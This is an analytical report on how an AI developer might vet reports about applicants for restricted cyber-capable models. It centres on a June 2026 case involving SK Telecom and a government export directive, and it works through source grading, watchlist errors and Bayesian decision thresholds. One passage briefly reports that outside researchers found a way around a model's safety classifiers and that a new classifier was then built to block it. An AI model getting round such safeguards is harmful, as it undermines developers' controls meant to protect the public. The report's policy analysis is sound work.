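Matches against public lists are the easiest reports to check. The US Treasury publishes the names of people and companies under sanctions, often with aliases, dates of birth and passport numbers. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. An applicant can read the entry and dispute it. A listing shows that a government has restricted dealings with someone, but the reason may be unrelated to computers, such as an oil shipment. A clean search shows little, because governments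 list people only after learning what they did, and a company registered last month is unlikely to be on any list. A search can also miss companies that the Treasury has never named but that fall under its sanctions because sanctioned people own at least half of them.

A developer's own systems may produce many more reports than the lists do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's outputs. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, than for any earlier launch, and later added a classifier that flags harmless coding work even more often. A flag may therefore mean only that a user came near a sensitive subject, which a firm that tests network security does every day.

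These flags are still valuable, because the developer often has the conversation behind them and a person can read it. The reviewer may need to do so quickly, before the conversation is deleted. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If a company deletes conversations after such a period but keeps the flags, later reviewers can't check the accusations.

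Another developer can report something that no single company would see, such as that a user it banned for building malware has applied elsewhere under a new name. But the developer that receives the warning often gets only the conclusion, without the user's conversations, and the two companies may have different rules. The security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" got it back eleven days later. If OpenAI had warned other developers on the first day, they could have kept a report that OpenAI no longer believed, unless their sharing rules required corrections.

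Tips from individuals may be the only evidence of what goes on inside a small firm. A former employee might know that the owner lends out the firm's login, but might also hold a grudge after losing a dispute over pay. The office should ask for details it can check, such as dates, documents and the names of other witnesses, and should give anonymous informants a way to answer follow-up questions. It can't count on many tips, since the confidential reporting lines of the American select agent programme received one report in 2024.

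Government objections are the hardest to assess. An agency may have informants, intercepted messages and border records that no private company could lawfully obtain, so it may be right about something the developer could never discover, yet share only its conclusion. The developer also needs to know whether the objection is a factual claim about the applicant or a policy preference. A claim that the applicant gave its access to a foreign intelligence service is true or false. But if the agency simply does not want companies with business in a particular country to have the model, further investigation of the applicant will not show that preference to be mistaken.

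### SK Telecom and the June 2026 directive

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in early June 2026 and lost its access within days, after the White House objected to its alleged ties to China. This is the best-known case of a government objecting to a named customer of an AI developer.

Most of what the public knows about the objection concerning SK Telecom comes from unnamed people. Anthropic announced the programme's growth in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and later published a statement on the government's directive and an account of the models' return. None of these mentions SK Telecom. The Washington Post described the objection on 15 June, relying on two anonymous White House officials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Asia Business Daily's *U.S.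 Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* gives more detail from the Post's report. Wired then identified the carrier as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Yoon's *SKT Joins Anthropic's 'Glasswing'* covers SK Telecom's own announcement that it had joined the programme.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Some weeks before the ban | Anthropic gives the government a list of 111 organisations, and the government approves it | Anonymous officials, via Asia Business Daily |
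| Later | Anthropic discloses that about 50 more organisations have access, but takes several days to name them. Officials begin to consider export controls | Anonymous officials, via Asia Business Daily |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries | Anthropic |
| 4 June | SK Telecom announces that it has joined | SK Telecom, via Yoon |
| Soon afterwards | The White House asks Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, and Anthropic does so at once | Wired, via Tom's Hardware |
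| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone | Anthropic |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |

The officials' two figures add up to roughly the 150 partners that Anthropic announced, but none of these accounts reconciles them. Anthropic said that the expansion followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with several groups, including the US government. That is compatible with the officials' complaint if the collaboration covered only the 111 names.

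The government's review of the list seems to have had no published rules. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an executive order earlier that month had set up voluntary testing of advanced models and explicitly avoided a licensing system. The press accounts describe no criteria for approving a customer, no deadline and no way for a company on the list to respond. They also do not explain what officials checked before approving the 111, so a developer could not safely treat approval as proof that a customer is harmless.

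Anthropic had also done its own checks, requiring every new partner to meet its security requirements before getting access. Herald Business, citing industry sources, reported that SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency already had access, while Samsung Electronics and the chipmaker SK hynix were still being checked. SK Telecom had therefore apparently passed, but checking whether a company can protect a model reveals little about whether the company would share it.

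SK Telecom denied the allegation, saying the anonymous sources' claims were unconfirmed and there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". Its two main rivals also had to respond, because the Post had not named the carrier. KT said an internal review had found no such issue. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos.

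Public facts suggest that SK Telecom's business in China is small but was once larger. The company earned about $1.9 million there in 2024 and employed seven people, according to its annual report. In 2004 it formed a joint venture, UNISK, with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. Two years later it bought $1 billion of China Unicom's convertible bonds, which became a stake of roughly 6.6%. It sold the stake for $1.3 billion in 2009. Its 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed an investment in UNISK worth about $17 million.

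The carrier therefore has some tie to China, as do many large companies. Tom's Hardware attributes the security concern to the carrier's parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, which belongs to the same group, received access in the same expansion, and none of these accounts mentions a White House objection to it. Officials may have known something specific about the carrier, worried more about telephone networks than chip factories, or treated two parts of one group inconsistently. "Ties to China" fits all three explanations, so it is a poor allegation to act on without further questions.

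It is not publicly known whether Anthropic asked any. It had good reason to cut off access first, since it could restore a carrier's access later but could not recall leaked information. An immediate suspension becomes a problem if nobody is then responsible for finding out whether the allegation was right.

Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Axios reported that the Commerce Department's letter required licences and that failing to comply would bring financial and civil penalties. Wired reported no such threat with the earlier request about SK Telecom, so Anthropic seems to have had more freedom to question that request than to question the directive.

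Anthropic wrote that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". It understood the concern to be a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. Even a clear rule can affect people it was not meant to cover if the fact it depends on has not been recorded. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for assessing users' nationality.

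Researchers at Amazon had reported the safeguard bypass. Anthropic reviewed the report, tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could do them too. Anthropic still built a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was, but they could run tests, while SK Telecom had no comparable way to test what officials believed about it.

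It is uncertain how much the carrier contributed to the ban. Officials cited by the Post presented it as one cause of a loss of trust that the bypass then made worse. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* also treats the two incidents as joint causes, while Tom's Hardware describes the bypass as a separate dispute. The official who spoke to Axios gave the bypass as the reason and, at least in Axios' summary, did not mention a Korean company.

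The ban ended in stages. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing access for its other American and foreign partners. According to an update the next day, access to both models was restored, but the update did not specify which partners this included. The same day, the Korean government and the Korean firms in the programme said they knew nothing beyond Anthropic's notice, according to 안 (2026), in *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나 [종합]*.

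Neither Anthropic nor SK Telecom appears to have said publicly whether the carrier ever got its access back. The end of the ban does not show that it did, because the White House had made a separate request about SK Telecom before the ban. At a press conference in Seoul on 17 June, Anthropic would not discuss the carrier or the conditions for restoring Korean partners' access, according to Shin's *Anthropic*, an article for the Korean outlet Edaily. Yet an agreement that Anthropic signed with South Korea's science ministry named SK Telecom among its local partners. Anthropic evidently still wanted to work with the carrier, though not necessarily on Mythos.

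### Who made the report, and how they know

The White House delivered the objection to SK Telecom but may not have originated it. The information could have come from an intelligence agency, a foreign government, a commercial database or an official who had read a company report. These sources deserve different amounts of trust, and a reviewer who records the source only as "White House" leaves no way to tell which of them supplied the information.

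Intelligence services grade a source and its information separately, using a two-character code often called the Admiralty Code after the British naval intelligence staff who developed it. NATO's version gives the source a letter and the information a number.

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
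| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A trusted informant who repeats an unlikely rumour might get B5, and a stranger whose story matches other evidence might get F1. On the public evidence, the allegation against SK Telecom would get F6, because nobody outside the government knows who made it and the carrier's accounts cannot show whether the company would pass on access to a model. A hurried reviewer might write B2 because the White House is an important institution and the carrier has had dealings in China, but that grade would make an unexplained allegation look as if it had been tested.

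Experiments suggest that analysts do not use the code consistently. In 1975 Michael Samet, a researcher for the US Army, asked officers what probabilities they attached to the grades, and their answers varied widely. Earlier Army research had found that people tended to choose matching letters and numbers, usually giving a 2 to a report from a B source, even though the two scales are meant to be rated separately.

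In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, David Mandel and colleagues reported two experiments with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. Each analyst saw every combination of letter and number and judged how likely the information was to be accurate. When the two grades conflicted, as in A5, the analysts agreed less with one another and were less consistent when they judged the same combination again. A vetting office most needs the code when the grades conflict. The groups were small, and the analysts judged grades without any report attached, so they may do better or worse on real cases. The experiments also varied the information's secrecy marking, which had no significant effect on how accurate the analysts thought the information was. The marking might have more influence on AI company staff who seldom see classified material.

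The code still makes a reviewer consider the source separately from the information, but a vetting office should write out its reasons for each grade. British police use a more specific scale, which records whether the source knows the information directly, indirectly with corroboration, or only indirectly. It also has grades for information whose basis is unknown and information the police suspect is false. A reviewer doesn't need the source's name to ask an agency whether the source saw the reported event or heard about it from somebody else.

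Allegations often become firmer as people repeat them. On 14 June, The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that officials feared a "China-linked group" had gained access to the model. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Semafor had said it was unclear which organisation this was or how it got in. The Post's story then made clear that Anthropic had given a customer access. But an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), said that the customer "had unauthorized access". This may have meant that the government had not approved the access, but a reader would more likely picture a break-in.

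Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, suffered far more from the same process. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police noticed him in October 2001, when officers saw him at an Ottawa café with a man they were investigating. The police asked US customs to watch for Arar and his wife, and described them both, without any basis, as "Islamic Extremist individuals" suspected of links to al-Qaeda. American officials stopped him in New York in September 2002 and sent him to Syria, where jailers held him for almost a year and tortured him.

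A Canadian public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor reported in 2006 that there was no evidence Arar had committed any offence or threatened Canada's security. O'Connor concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on the inaccurate Canadian information, though he could not be certain because the US government did not take part in the inquiry. Canada later paid Arar C$10.5 million in compensation, plus legal costs.

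The officers who watched the café saw Arar meet a suspect, but the Mounted Police gave American officials a conclusion about his beliefs and associations. Grading the source's reliability would not have protected Arar, because American officials had good reason to trust the Mounted Police and would have graded them highly. Asking what the officers had personally observed would have been more useful. In the case of the security-testing firm, the reviewer should likewise ask the agency what the owner handed over, to whom, and whether anyone saw it happen.

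### The right person, recorded correctly

Many watchlist matches flag the wrong person. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2006 that about half of the tens of thousands of possible matches referred to the government's Terrorist Screening Center were misidentifications. In 2004 Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing that airline staff had repeatedly stopped him because his name resembled one on a watchlist. A freelance security researcher called Kim, a surname that about a fifth of South Koreans share, would have more trouble resolving a mistaken match than Kennedy, who could ring the head of the department responsible.

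Translation can also garble names. In English-language coverage of the SK Telecom affair, the model Mythos appears as "Mitos" and, in Herald Business, as "Mithril". People's names can change in the same way when they are transliterated, so a reviewer should match a passport or registration number rather than rely on spelling. For companies, the reviewer must also establish which part of a group the report concerns. An allegation about SK Group, one about SK Telecom and one about a single SK Telecom engineer require different decisions.

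Even when a record names the right person, it may not reflect what its originator meant. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a watchlist form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form instructed agents to tick the lists on which a person should *not* appear, but the agent misread it and did the opposite, which put her on the no-fly list. In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed and detained her when she tried to board a flight. She was recovering from surgery and using a wheelchair. They let her fly home the next day, but the government then revoked her visa and she could not return to finish her studies in person.

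Ibrahim sued, and the agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013, nearly nine years after he made it. By the time of the trial, the government conceded that she posed no threat to national security, and in 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered it to correct its records. Until then, an official who consulted the list saw a mistaken entry, even though an FBI agent had really submitted it and it identified the right woman.

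Whoever receives a report should write down in a plain sentence what the office now believes and plans to do, then ask the originator to confirm it. This takes little effort and can catch misunderstandings. For example, the office might write, "You are telling us that this owner sold tools to criminals in 2023, and you want us to refuse the whole firm." The agency could then reply that it only wanted the developer to be careful.

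Audits found mistakes of this general kind on the watchlist. In 2007 the US Justice Department's inspector general tested 105 records that had already gone through the Terrorist Screening Center's routine quality checks, and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. Many of these were missing or mismatched details, so the figure does not measure how many people were wrongly listed, but it does show that many faulty records can pass a quality check. Bad records can lead to wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals. The same audit found 20 records of known or suspected terrorists that had not reached the officials who screen people at borders and elsewhere.

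### How old the information is

An accurate report can become misleading as it ages. The inspector general returned to the subject in 2009 and found that the FBI had kept nearly 24,000 people on the watchlist because of outdated or irrelevant information. In 72% of a sample of closed investigations, the bureau had removed the subject's name late. It had also failed to put forward 15% of the people under terrorism investigation whom the auditors thought it should have listed.

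The FBI's agents had much more reason to add names than to remove them, since nobody wants to be responsible for leaving out a terrorist. A developer's staff would feel the same pressure. They also depend on outside agencies to tell them when a report has lapsed, and an agency that has closed its investigation may forget that it had warned an AI company.

A reviewer needs to know when the conduct happened and when anybody last confirmed the report. For example, SK Telecom sold its stake in China Unicom in 2009, but press accounts in June 2026 still mentioned it. The former stake is fair background on the company's history but weak evidence about whom the carrier answers to now. SK Telecom's remaining investment in UNISK is small but current, so a reviewer should pay more attention to it.

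Old information can still be useful. A company's owners may stay the same for decades, and someone who sold stolen data ten years ago may still know the buyers. But a report of a login from a suspicious address may be useless after a few months. The office has to consider what could have changed since each report was made, instead of applying one expiry date to every kind of report.

### What the originator stands to gain

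Almost everyone in the June affair had an interest in its outcome. Amazon, which reported the safeguard bypass, was Anthropic's largest investor, with a cumulative stake of about $13 billion, but also had its own AI models. It therefore had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to slow it down. Gizmodo pointed out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns The Washington Post, which published the officials' story about the Korean carrier. There is no evidence that his ownership influenced the article.

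The officials had an interest too. The government had just forced a widely used product offline, and that decision was easier to defend on an account in which Anthropic had hidden customers from the government. The two sides were already in dispute. Bove recounts that earlier in the year the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and preferred to call the ban a misunderstanding.

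None of this shows who was right. Amazon's report described something real, whatever Amazon hoped to achieve with it, and Anthropic changed its safeguards in response. A source's motive is more useful for deciding how much to check before acting. If a rival testing firm reports that an applicant works for criminals, the reviewer should ask for documents before taking any lasting action. The same claim deserves somewhat more initial trust if it comes from a client who loses a supplier by making it.

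### Whether two reports are really one

Two Asia Business Daily articles, a Gizmodo article and *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model* (Gyu, 2026) repeated the story of the 111 approved organisations and the 50 later additions. All four took it from the Post, which relied on anonymous officials, so a reviewer who collected them would still have only one source. Wired's account may add a second, since it supplied the carrier's name and the detail that Anthropic complied at once, but readers cannot rule out that Wired spoke to the same officials.

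Secrecy makes it harder to detect when seemingly separate reports share a source. Newspapers usually say where they got a story, while an agency may pass on another agency's report as its own. For example, while Arar was in prison in Syria, Syrian military intelligence gave Canada's ambassador a summary of what he had supposedly confessed. Canadian officials passed it to their own security agencies without warning them that it was probably obtained by torture. The Syrians were holding Arar because the Americans had sent him there, and the Americans had very likely acted on what Canada told them. A reader who did not know this history could have taken the summary for independent confirmation from abroad.

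AI developers could also create circular reporting. After the ban, Anthropic promised to investigate significant patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government about them. Suppose its classifier wrongly flags a testing firm, Anthropic tells an agency, and the agency warns OpenAI. If OpenAI then mentions the firm to Anthropic, this will look to Anthropic's reviewer like outside support for the original flag. Counting the same report twice can seriously distort a decision, so any calculation that weighs reports has to allow for repetition. When a report arrives, the reviewer can ask its originator whether any part of it came from an AI company or another agency. An agency can usually answer yes or no without exposing anyone.

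### An intake form

The person who receives a report should fill in a short form before anyone decides what to do about the applicant. They can ask a government agency most of the questions without asking who its source is. If an answer is missing, the form should say "unknown" or "agency declined to answer", because readers could mistake a guess for a fact. The form doesn't ask for an overall score because a score would hide missing answers. The right-hand column shows the form filled in for SK Telecom using only public information. Anthropic and the White House may have been able to fill in more.

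| Question | SK Telecom, from public information |
|---|---|
| What does the report say the applicant did, in the originator's own words? | "Ties to China"; no specific conduct |
| Who first made the report, and who passed it on? | Originator unknown; the White House passed it on |
| Did the originator see this, hear it from someone else or infer it? | Unknown |
| Exactly which person or company does it concern, and which identifying number confirms that? | SK Telecom, though the concern may lie with SK Group |
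| When did the conduct happen, and when did anyone last confirm it? | Unknown. The carrier sold its China Unicom stake in 2009 but still has a small joint investment |
| What does the originator gain or lose if the office acts? | Unknown for the originator; the White House was in dispute with Anthropic |
| Does any other report support it, and could both come from one source? | Several press accounts, most of them from a single Post story |
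| What has the office checked for itself? | Chinese revenue of about $1.9 million in 2024 and seven staff there |
| Is this information, a request or a legal order? | Apparently a request |
| Has the originator confirmed the office's written summary? | Unknown |
| What has the office done so far, and who will look at it again, on what date? | Access revoked at once; no public sign of a further review |

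## How much weight to give a report the applicant has not seen

A reviewer who has filled in the intake form still has to decide how much the report should change their opinion of the applicant. Intuition is a poor guide to this, because even if most of the dangerous applicants have such a report, very few of the applicants who have one may be dangerous. Harmless applicants are so much more numerous that even a low rate of mistakes produces many reports about them.

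### Bayes' rule

The standard way to combine a report with what the reviewer knew before is Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes. Its most convenient form here uses odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If 10 of 10,000 applicants are dangerous, the base rate is 0.1% and the odds that a given applicant is dangerous are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is the share of dangerous applicants who have a report of this kind divided by the share of harmless applicants who do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the medical equivalent, a test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1 to 4 give a probability of 0.25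 divided by 1.25, or 20%.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has 10,000 applicants, 10 of them dangerous. Outside agencies file a certain kind of report on 60% of the dangerous applicants and 1% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 60. The odds that an applicant with such a report is dangerous are 60 to 999, or about 1 to 17, a probability of 5.7%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Six of the 10 dangerous applicants have a report, as do about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. So 6 of the roughly 106 applicants with a report are dangerous.

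Reviewers should probably do this calculation with counts rather than probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved such problems when given counts, compared with 4% when given probabilities. Because about three-quarters failed even with counts, an office should also give its reviewers a worksheet.

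The report in the example is strong evidence, since an applicant who has one is 57 times more likely to be dangerous than the average applicant, but 94% of applicants with a report are harmless. A reviewer who considers only the strength of the evidence commits the base-rate fallacy. The opposite mistake is to treat a clean file as proof that an applicant is safe. Four of the 10 dangerous applicants have no report, so a clean file lowers the chance of danger only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500.

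### The polygraph table

The US government faced this problem when it used polygraphs (lie detectors) to look for spies among its own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates the expected results of testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The results depend on how strong a reaction counts as a failure, so the report calculates them for two thresholds.

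| | Set to catch most spies | Set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies among them | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees among them | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

These figures are calculated, because nobody knows how many spies work in a real agency. The council also assumed a more accurate test than it thought the polygraph could be. Its figures give a failed test a likelihood ratio of about 5 at the first setting and 51 at the second. The invented report has a ratio of 60, so it is slightly more informative than the test at the second setting, and it catches three times as many of the dangerous people. A real confidential report could easily be worse than the invented one.

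People who fail the same test are much more likely to be guilty when guilt is common. The National Research Council calculated that if 10,000 criminal suspects took the test and half were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. An agency whose reports have proved reliable in criminal investigations may therefore overestimate how reliable they are for screening ordinary applicants.

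The council concluded that if agencies used polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to start a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

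A statement on polygraph screening in the Federation of American Scientists' collection of congressional documents argued that a test lets an agency concentrate its investigators on the smaller group who reacted to it. At the sensitive setting, that group is a sixth of the staff and contains eight of the ten spies. This is a reasonable defence of a weak test, but only if somebody then investigates the group. The council noted that medicine often follows a crude screening test with a more accurate one, and that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph. A vetting office is better placed to follow up because it can check documents, ring clients and sometimes ask the applicant.

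### Two reports, or the same report twice

Suppose a second originator files an equally strong report on the same applicant. The two reports are independent if a mistake by one originator doesn't make the same mistake by the other more likely. If they are independent, the reviewer multiplies the odds by 60 again, to 3,600 to 999, and the probability rises from 5.7% to 78%. On average, only one of the 9,990 harmless applicants would have both reports.

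If the second report is a copy of the first, every applicant who is the subject of the first is also the subject of the second, whether or not they are dangerous. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the applicant is dangerous stays at 5.7%.

Many real cases would fall between these extremes. A second agency might do some work of its own after reading the first agency's report. If it backs the report in 80% of cases where the applicant is dangerous and in 40% where the applicant is harmless, its support has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability to about 11%. The reviewer should ask how much more likely the second report would be if the applicant were dangerous than if the applicant were harmless, *given that the first report already exists*.

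*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2017) found in experiments that many people count the same information twice when it reaches them by different routes. A reviewer who did so here would estimate the chance of danger at 78% when it was 5.7%.

An office could avoid many wrongful refusals by requiring two independent reports before refusing anyone, but it would miss more dangerous applicants. Only 36% of dangerous applicants would have both reports, while 60% would have at least the first. The National Research Council describes the same trade-off in medicine, where doctors who act only after several positive tests raise fewer false alarms but miss more disease.

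### What a reply is worth

An applicant's reply can correct mistakes that the reviewer cannot spot. Suppose the office gives all 106 flagged applicants a gist and considers their replies. Suppose 80% of the harmless applicants clear themselves, and 10% of the dangerous ones clear themselves by lying. On average, about 20 harmless and 5.4 dangerous applicants remain under suspicion. The share of dangerous people among those under suspicion has risen from 5.7% to 21%.

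The reply therefore gives the reviewer evidence as well as protecting the applicant. Failing to answer the allegation has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, because 90% of the dangerous applicants fail and only 20% of the harmless ones do. About 80 harmless people clear their names, but so do 0.6 dangerous people on average. About 0.7% of the cleared group is therefore dangerous, seven times the base rate, so it would make sense to watch their use more closely for a while.

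The value of an applicant's reply depends largely on how specific the gist is. An applicant who is told only of "a security concern" can deny it but can't disprove it. If such a vague notice allowed only 30% of harmless applicants to clear themselves, along with 10% of dangerous ones, about 7% of the remaining applicants would be dangerous, hardly more than if nobody had replied. The reply would also be useless if liars were as convincing as honest people.

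AI developers have some experience of replies, but it comes from appeals against account bans rather than from access programmes. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 (about 4%) succeeded. Replies evidently change some decisions. But these figures cannot replace the invented 80% and 10%, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the banned users were harmless or how many of the reinstated ones had lied. There was also only about one appeal for every 29 bans in the 2026 figures.

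### When to refuse

Whether to refuse someone depends on how much harm the tool could do, as well as on the probability that the applicant is dangerous. A 5.7% probability might be acceptable for a tool that fixes software but too high for one that attacks power grids.

Let *p* be the probability that the applicant is dangerous, *B* the benefit lost by a wrongful refusal and *H* the harm of a wrongful approval. If the reviewer approves, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If the reviewer refuses, it is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Refusal is better when

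*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *H* gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *B* / *H*

The reviewer should refuse when the odds of danger exceed the ratio of the benefit lost by a wrongful refusal to the harm caused by a wrongful approval. In the example, the odds are 60 to 999, so the reviewer should refuse only if the harm is more than about 17 times the benefit.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to work by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. A doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes a threshold set by the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. Hamm (2015) states this threshold in odds, as above. Refusing an applicant corresponds to treating a patient.

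The table applies the rule to the invented example.

| What the reviewer has | Chance of danger | Refuse if harm is more than this many times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.04% | 2,470 |
| One report, convincing reply | 0.7% | 133 |
| One report, no chance to reply | 5.7% | 17 |
| One report and a copy of it | 5.7% | 17 |
| One report, unconvincing reply | 21% | 3.7 |
| Two independent reports, no chance to reply | 78% | 0.28 |

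*B* and *H* have to be in the same units, which is hard, and each counts only the difference that access makes. *H* is the extra harm that a dangerous applicant could do with access, beyond what they could do with other tools. *B* includes the flaws that a legitimate tester would have found and reported, and the tester's lost income. *B* is usually larger for an existing user than for a new applicant. The National Research Council made this point about staff, who have skills that an agency would have to replace and lives built around the job. A report that justifies turning away a new firm may therefore not justify cutting off one that has organised its work around the model.

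Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. A reviewer would make this mistake by believing a report more readily because the applicant wants to test power grids. The danger to the grid should count only toward *H*, because it is not evidence that the report is true.

The rule can also be used to estimate the value of notifying applicants. Suppose the harm from a wrongful approval is 50 times the benefit lost through a wrongful refusal. Without replies, the best policy is to refuse all 106 flagged applicants, which loses the benefit of about 100 approvals. With replies, the office refuses 20 harmless people and admits 0.6 dangerous people on average, which halves the total loss to the equivalent of 50 approvals. That saves a little under half the benefit of one approval for each person notified, which the office could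 weigh against the risk of exposing a source. But if the harm from a wrongful approval were more than 133 times the benefit lost through a wrongful refusal, the reviewer would refuse even people with convincing replies, so hearing them would change nothing.

### Limited and logged access

Besides granting or refusing access, a reviewer can investigate further or grant access with restrictions. Similarly, in Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), doctors can order another test when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds.

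A restriction is useful if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If it keeps a share *b* of the benefit and a share *h* of the harm, restricted access is better than refusal when the odds of danger are below (*b* × *B*) / (*h* × *H*). It is better than full access when the odds are above ((1 − *b*) × *B*) / ((1 − *h*) × *H*). The table applies these formulas to an applicant with one report and no reply, again using invented shares.

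| Applicant and restriction | Benefit kept | Harm kept | Restriction is best when harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that receives only a list of flaws and fixes | 70% | 10% | 5.6 to 117 times the benefit |
| Testing firm that receives only a list of flaws and fixes | 10% | 5% | 16 to 33 times the benefit |
| Testing firm with full capabilities, logged and confined to named projects | 90% | 50% | 3.3 to 30 times the benefit |

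If a wrongful approval did 50 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the hospital should get restricted access instead of a refusal. The testing firm should still be refused, whichever restriction is available, because it needs the outputs that make the tool dangerous. Its best hope is a chance to answer the report. A convincing reply would lower the odds of danger to about 1 to 133, and the best choice would then be full capabilities with logging.

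The developers already have such controls. OpenAI, for example, restricts which projects and internet addresses can reach GPT-6 Cyber. It also states that approving a customer for Daybreak does not by itself stop OpenAI from retaining that customer's data. Logs reduce harm if somebody reads them soon enough to intervene. They help much less against a user who needs only one exploit, because there may be no later misuse to prevent.

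Logs also provide evidence. Suppose half of dangerous users would do something suspicious within three months, and 2% of harmless users would do something that looked the same. Three clean months would then roughly halve the odds that a user is dangerous. This is modest reassurance, and a patient attacker could deliberately avoid suspicious behavior for that long.

### When nobody knows the base rate

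The calculation depends on the share of applicants who are dangerous, which no developer knows. The National Research Council accepted that nobody ever knows this base rate in screening, but thought that people could put rough bounds on it. To estimate the rate of spies, its method was to take the 139 Americans known to have been charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, add estimates of those caught in secret and those never caught, and divide by the number of people with access to secrets. A developer could do the same, starting with the users it has caught misusing restricted models. It should not borrow the government's figure, because government staff have been through background checks but anyone can apply to a developer online.

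The reviewer can then try several base rates. With the same report as before:

| Base rate | Flagged applicants who are dangerous | Refuse if harm is more than this many times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.7% | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 87% | 0.15 |

Someone who thinks the harm is 200 times the benefit would refuse access in every row, so they don't need a better estimate of the base rate. If they thought it was 50 times, they would refuse in every row but the first. Uncertainty about the base rate matters only when plausible rates lead to different decisions, and then it is a reason to gather more evidence or restrict access in the meantime.

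An office can also calculate an upper limit on the share of flagged applicants who are dangerous, without knowing how often dangerous people attract reports. The limit is the base rate divided by the share of all applicants who are flagged. If 1 applicant in 1,000 is dangerous and about 1 in 100 has a report, then at most about 1 flagged applicant in 10 is dangerous, even if the originators report every dangerous person. The office can count its reports from the first day, so it can calculate this limit for any base rate it wants to try.

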